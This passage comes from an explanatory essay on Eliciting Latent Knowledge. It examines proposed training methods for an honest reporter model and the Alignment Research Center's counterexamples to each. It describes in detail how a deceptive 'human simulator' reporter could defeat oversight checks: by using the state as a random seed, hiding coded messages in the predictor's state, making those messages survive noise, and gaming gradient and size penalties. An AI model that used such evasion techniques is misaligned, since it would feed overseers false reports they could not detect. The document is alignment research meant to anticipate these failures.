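Each cell has a fixed address in this example because the predictor's state is a map of the world. Other predictors may have no such layout. The Center describes one that keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. A fact's position on this list depends on which other facts the predictor recorded and in what order, or on details so minor that the position is practically random.

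Suppose the list has 10,000 entries, the claim about the diamond is equally likely to be any of them, and the developer lets the reporter read a fixed set of 100. The reporter can then read the claim in only 1% of episodes, and in the rest the reporter may have to guess. If the developer raises the limit to 5,000 entries, the reporter still misses the claim half the time, even though the restriction is now much weaker.

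A person with access to the list would search it for any mention of the diamond. A reporter can do the same, but then it reads different entries in different episodes and is no longer local. It may also stop at "no viewer will notice anything" before it reaches "the diamond is gone". The Center concludes that a developer seems forced to let the reporter choose what to read, which brings back the earlier counterexample.

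One could instead train the predictor to keep each kind of fact in its own fixed place, but this could make a predictor that relies on the flexibility of a list much slower or less accurate. A fixed layout needs a place for every fact that might matter in any episode, while a list needs room only for the facts that matter in the current one. The problem, as Christiano and colleagues state it, requires the modified model to run in about the same time as the original and to predict about as well.

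The list is a possible predictor, so locality can't be part of a guarantee. The example isn't evidence of how often trained networks lack fixed locations, and a developer who found such locations in a particular network could still use them for the questions they cover. The lack of a guarantee also matters for proposals that change the predictor's state through the reporter, because the right variables to change are much easier to identify when the reporter is local.

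Letting the reporter see only a small portion of the state while it computes raises the same difficulty. Ideally, a direct translator can do most of its computation on one portion, as it does with the nine cells, while a human simulator has to combine clues from the whole video. But a portion fixed by the developer may not contain the claim about the diamond, and a reporter that picks its own portion can pick one that determines what people will believe.

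### Random subsets

Choosing the variables at random avoids both problems in principle, because nobody needs to know which variables represent a fact and the reporter can't look for the most convenient evidence. The developer trains a large ensemble of reporters, each reading a different random subset of the variables, and hopes that some subsets are enough for direct translation but not for simulating a human. The Center replies that there may be almost no such subsets if human simulators depend on far fewer variables than direct translators do.

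As an illustration, suppose that translation requires 1,000 particular variables and simulation requires five others. The video has many more than five pixels, but the predictor may hold a compact summary of it, or of what viewers will make of it. If the developer shows each variable with probability r, independently of the rest, then

- translation is possible with probability r¹⁰⁰⁰;
- simulation is possible with probability r⁵;
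- translation is possible and simulation is not with probability r¹⁰⁰⁰ · (1 − r⁵).

| Share of variables shown (r) | Translation possible | Simulation possible | Only translation possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | 3.1% | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| 99% | 0.0043% | 95.1% | 0.0002% |
| 99.9% | 36.8% | 99.5% | 0.18% |
| 99.99% | 90.5% | 99.95% | 0.045% |

If the developer hides half the variables, most subsets rule out simulation, but no ensemble would ever include a subset that permits translation. Translation has a reasonable chance only if the developer shows nearly all the variables, and the subset then almost always includes the five that the simulator needs. When the developer shows 99.9% of the variables, simulation is possible in 99.5% of the subsets that permit translation.

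The remaining 0.18% is about one subset in 545, so a large ensemble could contain one. Under the alarm rule from the practical plan, one honest reporter can be enough to expose a theft. But this figure depends on the simulator's information existing in only one place. If the predictor holds three separate copies of it, then even at the best setting (about 99.7%), only about one subset in six million permits translation and breaks all three copies. If the simulator's five variables are among the translator's 1,000, every subset that permits translation also permits simulation.

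A developer could hide variables in groups instead of one at a time, for instance by dropping everything the network computes in its last layers. If all the simulator's information were in one group, this could considerably raise the odds of hiding it. The Center allows that cleverer patterns might be quantitatively stronger, but considers them vulnerable to the same counterexamples. To hide the variables the simulator needs and keep those the translator needs, the developer would have to know which are which.

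### Compressing the state first

Another way to limit the reporter's information is to have a separate model, the compressor, summarize the state before the reporter sees it. The compressor reads everything, so it does not matter where the predictor stores a fact. It can also combine variables, which a restriction to a subset does not allow. The proposal works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a large set of questions that the compressed state must be able to answer.
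2. The compressor takes the full latent state and produces the compressed state, Z.
3. Training rewards Z for supporting correct answers. It also penalizes either the size of Z or the success of another model in reconstructing the observations from it.
4. The reporter answers from Z alone.

If Z contains too little of the video to predict in detail what people will believe, the reporter has to handle uncertainty whenever it departs from the truth, so answering honestly should be the better strategy.

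In the counterexample, the compressor simulates the human viewer to work out how probable they would consider each possible world. It groups worlds with the same answers to all the chosen questions, then gives shorter codes to the groups the viewer would find more probable. Suppose there are three yes-or-no questions, and the viewer would consider only four combinations of answers possible, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Codes of one, two, three and three bits would then average 1.75 bits, compared with three bits for writing out the answers.

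This code reveals only what follows from the answers, so both penalties are low. It also copies the viewer's errors. After a theft that nobody could detect, Z records that the diamond is in the room, so even an honest reporter reading Z could not recover the truth. The Center considers this code substantially better on the penalty than any that would support direct translation, because it discards everything in the latent state that means nothing to humans.

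A compressor could also translate the predictor's knowledge into answers itself and store them in the same code. In training, those answers would be identical to the simulated ones, and the code would be just as short. Whether the compressor translates or simulates would then depend on which way of producing the code is easier.

The Center is unsure whether the simulating compressor is computationally feasible. The most naive version computes the probabilities of the answers by going through every possible world, and a human model with just 100 yes-or-no variables would have 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, or about 10³⁰. Some settings allow tricks that approximate the best code with little compute, but the Center calls it a further pessimistic assumption that such tricks are available. It thinks compression does make a bad reporter's job harder, and expects that in practice the best compressor would do something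 like translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. Compression is therefore more resistant to bad reporters than a limit on the number of variables, though a compressor that imitates people about tampering would still fail on the questions that matter.

In their *ELK contest submission* (2022), Krakovna, Varma and Kumar place the bottleneck at the reporter's output instead. The model has to make its predictions from that output, so a human simulator would leave the predictor with less information than a direct translator would.

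### Generating the state from the answer

Another contest entry does not restrict what the reporter reads at all, and a counterexample like the one with early beliefs looks harder to construct against it. The entry trains a generator that takes a question Q and an answer A and gives a probability distribution over the predictor's activations, z. Training penalizes the generator's complexity. To answer a new question, the system tries every possible answer and picks the one with the largest value of

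P(A | Q) · P(z | Q, A).

By Bayes' rule, this is the most probable answer given the question and the activations. For the answer "a diamond", an honest generator can use the predictor's representation of a diamond directly, while a dishonest one has to work out all the situations in which a person would give that answer, including one with a screen in front of the camera. Since people are right throughout the training data, this extra work doesn't improve the generator's performance on that data.

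The tentative counterexample is a generator that fills in the activations step by step. It first assumes that the person's answer is correct and that nobody has secretly tampered with the camera. In some episodes, it fills in the activations about tampering before those that determine where the diamond is. If they show undetectable tampering, it stops assuming that the answer is correct, because such an episode is unlikely to have been in the training data. The answer "a diamond" then no longer makes a real diamond more likely, so comparing the possible answers reveals little about the theft. Nobody has yet specified the generator precisely enough to show that training would select it over the honest one.

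## Rewarding sensitive and continuous answers

Some contest entries let the reporter read the predictor's whole latent state and score it on how its answers change when the state changes. One group of entries rewards answers that are sensitive to the state. Another entry penalizes answers that change abruptly when the state changes only slightly.

### Two worlds with one video

When two worlds lead to the same predicted video but the diamond is safe in only one of them, the direct translator's answers differ and the human simulator's do not. A developer could therefore reward variation:

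total loss = answer loss − λ · V

Here V measures how much the answers vary. The Alignment Research Center mentions measuring this by how hard the answers are to predict or by how strongly they respond to changes in the predictor's state. Any reporter's answers vary between different videos, so it is more useful to compare states that lead to the same video. For a yes-or-no question, V could be the probability that two such states, picked at random, get different answers, which gives the human simulator V = 0.

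Measuring V requires no labels, so the developer can apply the reward to episodes that people can't judge. Labelled episodes would not be enough, because the video already determines the answer in them, so even the direct translator gives the same answer for every state consistent with the video.

The post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the human simulator as one example of a reporter that reasons on its own instead of reading the predictor. A sensitivity reward penalizes every reporter that ignores the predictor. But a reporter can also read the predictor without getting any information from it.

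### The latent state as a random seed

A random seed is a number from which a program generates a series of arbitrary choices. In the Center's counterexample, the reporter computes which worlds a human would consider possible after watching the video and how probable each would seem. It then uses the latent state as a seed to pick one of these worlds and answers as if that world were real.

Suppose that after a certain video a person would think it 70% likely that the diamond is safe and 30% likely that someone has stolen it. The reporter takes some digits of the latent state that have nothing to do with the diamond and converts them into a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. It answers "yes, the diamond is safe" if u is below 0.7 and "no" otherwise. For one state in which the diamond is safe and another in which it is gone, the possible results are:

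| Answer when the diamond is safe | Answer when it is gone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

The two answers differ 42% of the time, but when they do, they are both wrong as often as they are both right. The chance of a "yes" is 70% whether or not the diamond is there, so the answer gives no information about the theft.

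This reporter's answers can even vary more than the direct translator's. If the diamond is gone in a share q of the states behind this video, the direct translator has V = 2q(1 − q), which is 42% when q is 30% but only 9.5% when q is 5%. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns entrants that the breaker will look for a model that chooses its output to minimize whatever loss they propose. Here, such a model would answer "yes" and "no" equally often whenever people are unsure, which gives V = 50%, the maximum for any reporter that gives yes-or-no answers, including an honest one.

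The graded answers do not rule out this reporter. People ask only questions they feel sure about, so nobody grades the random answers. On the questions people do ask, the human assigns nearly all the probability to one answer, and the reporter picks that one. Using the latent state as a seed adds little work, so if simulating a human is much simpler and faster than direct translation, this reporter is too. The Center had already listed this counterexample and gave the best entries of this kind only honorable mentions.

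### A penalty based on gradients

The designers of one of these entries argue that it escapes the random-seed counterexample. They give the reporter the predictor's whole posterior distribution over latent states instead of a single state drawn from it. If p is the list of numbers that describes the posterior, each training step computes two gradients with respect to p:

- the answer gradient, G_A, which records how the probabilities of the reporter's answers change as each number in p changes;
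- the observation gradient, G_O, which records how the predicted video changes with the same numbers.

The developer then projects out of G_A everything that lies in the span of G_O. The remainder, written P·G_A, is the answers' response to small changes in p that leave the predicted video as it was. The regularizer is

R = ‖G_A‖ / ‖P·G_A‖

where the bars denote the length of a gradient. The reporter minimizes answer loss + λR, with λ = 0.1 in the designers' pseudocode. The predictor keeps the usual loss of a variational autoencoder.

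For example, suppose p has two numbers, and only the first affects the video. A human simulator might have the answer gradient (5, 0). Nothing is left after the projection, so R is infinite. If the second number represents the predictor's belief about the diamond, the direct translator might have the gradient (3, 4). This gradient has length 5 and the remainder has length 4, so R = 1.25.

The designers say that the random seed is no threat because the penalty is based on the posterior itself, not on a sample from it. But a reporter can use the numbers in p as a seed, just as it could use those in a single latent state. The designers also consider a reporter that simulates the human and then sets part of the human's probability distribution to zero, choosing the part with a seed taken from the predictor. They reply that its answers would differ from the plain human simulator's, so it would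 have a higher answer loss than an honest reporter.

How much higher depends on how far the answers have to move, and they may hardly have to move at all. R compares slopes, and a function can be steep everywhere without rising or falling much. Suppose that a human simulator's answer has slope 1 in the first number. Add a very fine zigzag in the second number, with slope 10 and height 0.001. Then

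R = √(1² + 10²) / 10 ≈ 1.005,

which is lower than the direct translator's 1.25. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.1005 and 0.125. The zigzag never changes the probability of an answer by more than 0.001, so it adds only about 0.001 to a logarithmic answer loss when the right answer is nearly certain. Ordinary training might struggle to find such a function, and a developer could make it harder by measuring the response to larger changes in p. But a breaker needs only a possible reporter, and this one has the lower total loss.

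The pseudocode also weakens the designers' reply in two ways, both easy to fix. First, it measures the gradients on a new episode but uses a question the human asked about a different episode, so nobody grades the answers whose variation it measures. Second, when it does grade an answer, it gives the reporter a single sample instead of the posterior.

The designers give their own counterexample, in which the predictor has learned how people interpret what they see. The reporter can then use this model of human judgment instead of building one. In the small example, the second number could represent the predictor's beliefs about how people interpret videos instead of its belief about the diamond. A reporter that relies on that number can again have the gradient (3, 4) and R = 1.25, like the honest reporter.

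The penalty works against some versions of this. If the predictor predicts that the person watching might break into the vault, it uses its model of that person to forecast the video. Changing the model then changes the forecast, and the projection removes that part of the gradient. The penalty has more trouble with a predictor that can work out what a person would think if shown any video, whether or not it forecasts that video. A reporter could use this general model, look up the forecast separately and combine the two. The designers concede that its measured dependence on the video could then be arbitrarily small.

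### Rewarding answers that help another AI

Random variation seems useless to anyone who wants to know about the diamond, so a larger group of entries rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task. The second AI usually has to guess the predictor's activations, but in other versions it predicts later observations, or tries to tamper with the sensors or defend them. This group includes the bottleneck that Krakovna, Varma and Kumar proposed.

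The idea is most plausible if the second AI has limited computing power. Answers that use the latent state as a seed contain information about that state, but recovering it may take far more computation than the second AI has.

A reporter can avoid this difficulty with a simple code. It can vary the wording of an answer without changing the meaning, or it can answer questions that people are unsure about by a fixed rule, such as saying "yes" whenever a particular activation is positive. If the diamond is gone in 5% of the states consistent with a video, a truthful yes-or-no answer carries about 0.29 bits of information about the state, while a coded answer that is "yes" half the time carries a full bit. The Center thinks such codes are almost always available, and it gave only an honorable mention to entries that they could defeat.

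The better entries restrict the wording of answers and require them to be consistent with one another. The reporter then has to hide its message in its choice of a whole world that a human would find plausible. For example, it could use events on the dark side of the moon, which no other answer constrains. A developer can drop such questions, but whenever people think tampering is possible, the video leaves open many relevant details that the reporter could use instead, including whether anyone tampered at all. Encoding information efficiently in this way may not always be feasible. The Center thought that assuming it sometimes is feasible required substantial further pessimism, and awarded these entries prizes.

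### Raising the screen faster

The continuity requirement, which won Sam Marks a prize, concerns two states that are nearly the same. A robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing it a film of the room with the diamond inside, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each attempt after that. In the ninth attempt it takes about 4 milliseconds, and the camera catches it going up. In the tenth it takes about 2 milliseconds and goes up entirely between two frames of the video.

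| Attempt | Does the video show the screen going up? | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | No | No | Yes |

Almost nothing in the world changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator's answers hardly change, but the human simulator's answer flips. According to the Center, the simulator in effect inverts the human's mapping from states of the world to observations, and the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous.

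A developer could look for pairs of episodes in which the predictor's latent states z₁ and z₂ are very close, and add a penalty for the difference between the reporter's answers:

total loss = answer loss + λ · |answer(z₁) − answer(z₂)|

The comparison works best for questions whose answers people expect to change gradually as the world does, such as the position or orientation of an object. The penalty needs no labels, so it could extend a label from a case people understand to one they don't. People can see the screen in the ninth attempt and label it correctly, so a reporter that has to answer almost the same way about the tenth will be right about that one too.

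This approach relies on a path of small steps from detectable to undetectable tampering. *Prizes for ELK proposals* asks entrants to allow for undetectable tampering that, as far as people can understand it, does not resemble any detectable kind. In that case, people could not construct the path themselves, although an algorithm could still search for nearby states.

The more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a small change in the world. The penalty uses the distance between latent states, but a predictor might describe the world in sentences. "The robber took the diamond" and "the robber did not take the diamond" are nearly identical strings, yet the direct translator has to give opposite answers, so it is penalized. If the camera shows the same video in both cases, the human simulator gives the same answer twice and avoids the penalty. A sensitivity reward is meant to separate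 these same two states, so the developer would be rewarding and penalizing the same honest change of answer.

One response is to train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, such as one in which the observations, or the way the world develops over time, change smoothly with the latent state. It is unclear whether such a representation always exists. Even a state that varies smoothly may have consequences that do not. In the Center's example, a ball's momentum changes continuously while its position a few seconds later changes abruptly. If the ball needs a speed of 2 metres per second to get over a ridge, it rolls back at 1.99 and goes over at 2.01, and its positions in the two cases are soon metres apart. A truthful answer about where the ball ends up has to change just as sharply, and a rule requiring smooth development over time would penalize an accurate model of the ball.

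The Center knew of no definition of continuity that avoids these problems, or even one under which the direct translator is reliably more continuous than the human simulator. As with sensitivity, measuring how strongly the answers depend on the latent state does not show what in the world that dependence is about. To determine that, someone has to judge whether the answers change in the right way when the state changes.

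## Testing the reporter by changing the predictor's state

The AI researcher Abram Demski won a prize in the ELK contest for a test in which a person makes that judgment. The developer changes the predictor's state until the reporter gives a different answer to one question, and a person checks whether the reporter's other answers change to match. The person doesn't have to work out what happened in the altered case, because they chose the alteration.

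### The procedure

The Alignment Research Center describes the test this way:

1. Take an episode from the data and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Pick a question Q and an answer A that differs from the one the reporter gave. The person can suggest these, or the developer can choose at random.
3. Make the smallest possible change to the latent state z that gets the reporter to answer A.
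4. Recompute every variable downstream of the change.
5. Ask the reporter a variety of other questions about the new state.
6. Ask the person whether the answers are plausible.

Step 3 is a constrained minimization:

minimize d(z, z′) over possible states z′, subject to reporter(Q, z′) = A

Here d measures the size of the change, for instance as the number of variables that differ. The verdict in step 6 can then serve as a regularizer:

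total loss = answer loss + λ · J

where J is larger the less plausible the person finds the answers. The smallest change depends on the reporter, so the developer has to repeat the search as training alters the reporter.

The test makes most sense if the predictor is a Bayes net. The developer gives a node a new value regardless of its parents' values, leaves the earlier nodes unchanged and lets the predictor recompute the later ones. In an ordinary neural network, the developer first has to decide which variables to treat as causes of which others.

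Suppose the diamond is safe, and we change the predictor's state so that the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter is the direct translator, the change should be to the nodes that record where the diamond is. The predictor then recomputes whatever depends on those nodes, such as the weight on the pedestal and the light that reaches the camera. Asked about these, the direct translator should say that the pedestal is empty and its weight sensor reads zero.

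The person has to treat the change as an intervention. If only the diamond's location changes, nobody has entered the room, and the answer to "Did anyone come in?" should still be "no". In an ordinary episode it would be strange for the diamond to move without anyone entering, and a judge who expected a robber would penalize the honest reporter for answering "no". To test a theft, the person should choose a question about theft, such as "Did somebody steal the diamond?"

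### What the person knows

In Demski's own account, *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), the reporter answers questions from the predictor's computation and also modifies the predictor to reason as if a specified answer were true. The developer doesn't tell the reporter which intervention is in force, and the reporter has no record of its earlier answers or of the change it made. It has to answer each question independently by examining the predictor.

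This could expose a human simulator. Suppose the person asks for a change after which someone has stolen the diamond but the predicted video is unchanged. The reporter makes the change, and the developer then resets the reporter. A human simulator sees a safe diamond in the video and says that the diamond is in the room. The person grading this answer marks it wrong because they specified the theft. The direct translator reads the altered nodes and says that the diamond is gone.

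In the Center's version, a developer can get the same effect by requiring z′ to lead to the same video as z. The human simulator depends only on the actions and the video, so if both stay fixed, no change to the rest of the state can alter its answer. The search then finds no solution, and the developer can reject the reporter. For the direct translator, a solution exists as long as the predictor can represent a theft hidden by successful tampering.

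Christiano and colleagues had sought a similar advantage by proposing to take labels from the vault's operator, but the operator could label only plans that a human could devise. In Demski's test, the person stipulates that the diamond is gone without having to devise a plan for the theft, however intricate it would have to be.

The stipulation determines the reporter's correct answer, but it doesn't establish that the altered state represents a theft. The counterexamples work because the only evidence for that comes from the reporter, which either makes the change itself or determines through its answers which changes count.

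### Translation that preserves counterfactuals

Demski arrived at the test by asking what makes a translation correct. On the correspondence theory of truth, a belief is true if it corresponds to the world, as an accurate map corresponds to a territory, but the theory is little help until someone specifies the correspondence. Philosophers sometimes imagine a radical interpreter, who knows all the relevant facts about the world and must work out what a language means. Demski prefers to imagine one ordinary agent, Alice, judging the beliefs of another, Bob, because imagining an interpreter who sees reality directly means assuming what reality consists of. Alice can compare Bob's beliefs only with her own, which requires a description they can share.

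"Left" and "right" depend on which way the speaker is facing, unlike "west" and "east". Demski calls the two kinds of description first-person and third-person perspectives. The reporter has to translate the predictor's first-person perspective into the third-person one that humans use.

A small example shows what such a translation can carry across. There are three events, A, B and C, and each may or may not happen, which gives eight possible worlds:

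| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| B happens | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C happens | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All eight worlds are equally probable beforehand, and world 5 is the real one. Agent 1 can observe A and B, while Agent 2 can observe B and C. Agent 1 sees that A happened and B did not, which leaves worlds 1 and 5 at 50% each. In Agent 2's terms, B did not happen and C has a probability of 50%, so Agent 2 would conclude that Agent 1 knows about B but not about C. Translating back gives worlds 0, 1, 4 and 5 a probability of 25% each. This loses the information that A happened, since A now has a probability of only 50% even though Agent 1 observed it.

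We can test the translation with a counterfactual in which B happened. Agent 1 would be left with worlds 3 and 7, and the translation would report that B happened and that C is still at 50%. Agent 2 gets the same result by changing B directly in the translated beliefs. For every change that both agents can describe, a good translation gives the same result whether we alter the original beliefs and then translate them, or translate them first and then alter the translation. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, develops a general theory of when a simple causal model is, in a related sense, a faithful simplification of a network.

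The most direct way to apply this idea would be to compare the predictor's computation with the human's causal model from the outside. In a weather simulation that runs events forward, raising the air pressure at one point has roughly the same consequences as in a real storm. Demski points out that this match disappears when a predictor reasons backward from evidence. For example, Markov chain Monte Carlo, an inference method, repeatedly revises its guess about each variable in light of the others. Evidence about a later event can change the guess about an earlier one, so the computation can run from effect to cause.

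Recomputing downstream values can undo the intervention. If the developer changes "safe" to "stolen" and lets the sampler continue, the sampler may restore "safe" because the evidence still favors it. Demski avoids this by asking the reporter to change how the predictor reasons and comparing the results in human terms, but the developer then has no independent way to check what the reporter changed.

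The human's causal beliefs may also be wrong. Demski suggests averaging the penalty over the causal models a human considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a human assigns two models probabilities of 70% and 30%. A reporter that fits the first perfectly and fails completely on the second gets a penalty of 0.3, while one that fits only a model the human considers 1% likely gets 0.99. The test can therefore penalize an honest reporter whose predictor has discovered something people find improbable. Demski accepts that human judgment is not a definitive test, but expects the plausibility of a reporter's story to provide some useful information.

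### Knowledge as tracking the truth

Demski also draws on Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick proposed that a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- if it were not true, the person would not believe it;
- if it were true, the person would believe it.

These conditions replace the traditional requirement that the belief be justified, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Philosophical Explanations*. Someone whose belief is true by accident would hold the same belief in a close possible world where it is false. The human simulator fails in this way. Its answer that the diamond is in the room may be right, but it would have given the same answer after a theft that humans couldn't detect. Demski's test tries to produce the theft case artificially.

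According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now reject the condition that a person who knows a claim would not believe it if it were false. The entry gives the example of George, who can see his hands and knows that he has them. If George had no hands and a demon were deceiving him, he would still believe that no demon was deceiving him. The condition therefore implies that George knows he has hands but does not know that he isn't a handless victim of a demon. *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington 2020) presents 13 further counterexamples to Nozick's theory.

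These objections matter less for a test of reporters than for a definition of knowledge. A developer wants answers that change when the diamond disappears, whether or not this matches the ordinary use of "know". If someone has deceived the predictor as thoroughly as the demon deceives George, the predictor has no knowledge of the theft for a reporter to convey.

An objection from Saul Kripke, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more worrying. Henry drives past a red barn in a county full of fake barn fronts. He can't tell the fakes from real barns, but all the fakes happen to be green. If there were no red barn in front of him, he wouldn't believe he saw one, so his belief meets the condition by luck. A reporter could likewise give the right answer under every intervention the developer tries by relying on a feature that has nothing to do with the diamond.

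Demski doubts that counterfactuals are the right way to define the predictor's knowledge. Suppose the predictor sees someone push the first domino in a chain and knows that nothing will interfere. It surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if somebody did hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, since its evidence would be the same. The counterfactual definition thus implies that the predictor did not know the domino would fall in the original case. Demski therefore proposes using conditional probabilities, which measure how often the belief and the fact occur together.

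The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush had made a similar change to Nozick's theory. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of her book of the same name, gives her conditions as

P(S believes p | p) > 0.95 and P(S does not believe p | not p) > 0.95

Arló-Costa objects that these probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero, and that the conditionals they express follow a different logic from counterfactuals. In his view, replacing counterfactuals with them changes the subject. Demski's reason for the replacement is practical. What people need in order to trust the reporter is a high correlation between its answers and the facts.

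As Demski warns, the correlation has to hold after training. If u is the share of thefts that nobody can detect, the human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the remaining 1 − u, so it meets the second condition whenever u is below 5%. In training u is zero, but it could be close to 100% among the thefts that the vault's AI later selects.

On this basis, Demski describes an ideal reporter that takes the probability distribution an ideal human reasoner would have, conditions it on the whole record of the predictor's computation, and reports the resulting probability of each answer. No other method that humans could come to trust would improve on this one, because it would already be part of their reasoning. Demski admits that the proposal is "a bit absurd", since it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and work out what it knows.

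This reasoning depends on the probabilities assigned to the eight worlds. Because they are equal, A is not evidence about C. If the worlds in which A and C agree (0, 2, 5 and 7) shared 90% of the probability equally and the others shared the rest, Agent 1's observations would give C a probability of 90%. For a real predictor, the human distribution would have to relate unfamiliar internal concepts to diamonds and robbers in the same way, which already requires solving the translation problem. Demski treats the ideal as a target for other proposals to approximate. The prize-winning test uses interventions instead, so it doesn't need that distribution.

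### When the smallest change is ambiguous

The Alignment Research Center gives two counterexamples to the test. In the first, the reporter is non-local, perhaps because the predictor doesn't store each fact in a fixed place. The reporter's answer then depends on many variables, and it may be unclear which ones to change.

A reporter might say the diamond is gone when more than half of 1,001 binary variables are 1. In the current episode, 500 of them are 1 and 501 are 0. The developer can change the answer by switching any one of the 501, and all these changes are the same size. But each variable affects different parts of the prediction, so the follow-up answers depend on which one the developer picks.

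Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, argues that an intervention is well-defined if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. The effect of interest here is how the other answers would change if the diamond were gone. The search doesn't identify that effect because there are 501 equally small edits with different consequences.

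The Center doesn't think it is possible in general to answer this counterexample by requiring a local reporter. It knows of several ways to define an intervention for non-local reporters but thinks none of them works. The counterexample means the developer may be unable to run the test at all, which is a different kind of failure from a simulator passing it.

Even for a local reporter, the smallest change that flips its answer may not be enough. In the Game of Life, a question about a glider depends on nine cells, five of which are live. Killing one live cell changes the answer to "no glider", but the other four keep interacting with their surroundings. The person would expect no glider but see the effects of a damaged one. A developer could instead require all nine cells to be dead, but the equivalent request may not be obvious in less familiar predictors.

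### A coded message in the state

In the Center's other counterexample, the reporter continually checks a fixed part of the predictor's computation, which the Center calls the signal. The reporter works as follows:

- If the signal looks normal, it answers as a human simulator.
- If the signal looks altered, it reads the alteration as a coded description of a counterfactual, such as "the diamond is stolen". It then simulates a person who sees the predicted video and answers questions about that counterfactual.

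The simplest way to make this reporter report a theft is to write "the diamond is stolen" in the signal, which requires no change to the diamond. The follow-up answers match what a person would expect after a theft, so the judge finds them plausible. In ordinary use the signal is normal, and the reporter does not report any theft that people cannot detect.

Such a message can be small. Suppose, for illustration, that the state consists of binary variables and there are a million possible yes-or-no questions. A counterfactual specifies one question and one answer, so 21 bits are enough to distinguish the two million possibilities. Another 20 bits can hold a pattern that marks the signal as altered and would appear by chance in about one episode in a million. Writing the message then changes at most 41 variables. Suppose also that a genuine change to the diamond's location involves 1,000 variables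 and that putting a visible clue into the video involves 5,000.

| Reporter | Smallest change that gives "stolen" | Variables changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Alter the diamond's location and related facts | 1,000 |
| Plain human simulator | Put a visible clue into the video | 5,000 |
| Simulator that reads the signal | Write a coded message | 41 |

For a simulator that reads the signal, the search selects an intervention that changes 41 variables over one that changes 5,000. The developer could add a penalty of μ for every variable changed, to try to favor natural interventions, but the penalty would be 1,000μ for the direct translator and 41μ for this simulator.

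The predicted video offers a partial check because the predictor, not the reporter, produces it. If the diamond were gone and the camera still worked, the pedestal should look empty, but a message in the signal may leave the picture unchanged. The simulated human can explain this by saying that a replica is on the pedestal. The judge can rule out a replica in advance, along with a screen, a recorded film and any other explanation the judge thinks of. Each stipulation makes the reporter's task harder, but the method works only if the judge can think of every explanation the reporter might use.

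### Changes that people can see

A human simulator can also pass without a code if the change affects the video. If it is asked for a state in which the diamond is stolen, it might produce one in which the camera plainly shows a robber carrying the diamond away. After the reset, it uses this video to report the theft and answer every further question sensibly.

When the reporter proposes the change itself, the developer has no guarantee that it is the smallest one available. A penalty on size would encourage smaller changes, but the simulator may still have the lower total loss if other terms favor it enough. With the figures in the table, the size penalty favors the direct translator over the plain simulator by 4,000μ. If a penalty on computation time favors the simulator by 2, the simulator has the lower total loss whenever μ is below 0.0005. Raising μ solves that problem but also strengthens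 the preference for the coded message, which needs the fewest changes.

Requiring the video to stay the same is a better defence. It directly rules out visible changes and leaves the plain human simulator unable to comply, but it does not prevent a coded message elsewhere in the predictor's state.

### Scrambling the message

Since the coded message is small, a developer might try to destroy it with noise. After the intervention, the developer would add small random disturbances throughout the predictor that don't affect the video, and repeat the questions many times. The developer would penalize the reporter if noise changed its answers much more often in the altered episode than in the original one.

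The reporter can protect its message by repeating it. Suppose noise flips each binary variable with a probability of 1%. A single copy of the 41-bit message survives intact 66% of the time. If the reporter writes each bit three times and takes the majority value, the message survives 98.8% of the time and uses only 123 variables.

Noise may even harm the direct translator more than the simulator. If the disturbances together change what the predictor represents, an honest answer should change too. A coded message could include a description of the original state, so the simulator's answers would stay the same as long as the message remained readable.

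Combining noise with a penalty on the number of variables changed limits how many times the reporter can repeat its message. This helps most when an honest change would be small, and least when the predictor spreads each fact over many variables. If an honest change alters 1,000 variables, the reporter can write each bit of its message 23 times and still change only 943. Noise that switched one variable in five would probably ruin the information the direct translator needs, but the message would still survive 97.6% of the time.

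### Separating the writer from the reader

A reporter that leaves a message for itself already knows the code. The developer could instead train several reporters independently and have one make the change and another answer the questions. If the video has to stay the same, the possible pairings give these results:

| Who makes the change | Direct translator answers | Human simulator answers |
|---|---|---|
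| Direct translator | Pass | Fail |
| Simulator that makes a genuine change | Pass | Fail |
| Simulator that leaves a coded message | Fail | Fail, unless it can read the code |

A failure shows that at least one of the two reporters is a simulator, but it may not show which. If the developer penalizes both, an honest reporter is sometimes penalized for its partner's message. Over many pairings, direct translators should still do better than simulators if simulators can't interpret each other's codes.

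Reporters trained on similar data might all settle on the same code, or some might be able to decipher other reporters' codes. Suppose one reporter in ten is a direct translator and the rest are simulators that share a code. When reporters answer questions about a change made by a randomly chosen partner, a direct translator passes about 10% of the time and a simulator about 90%. If each simulator has its own code instead, a direct translator still passes about 10% of the time, but a simulator almost never does.

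Another variation combines the test with compression. One reporter makes the change in the full state, a compressor summarizes the result, and a second reporter answers from the summary. This makes it harder for the first reporter to send the second a coded message, because compression should remove such irrelevant detail. However, the developer can't tell which reporter caused a failure and has to penalize both together. Training then treats them as one system and favors any message that survives compression, such as one hidden in features that affect the prediction. The compressor could also imitate human judgment itself, which is the counterexample to using compression alone.

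### Changing the input instead

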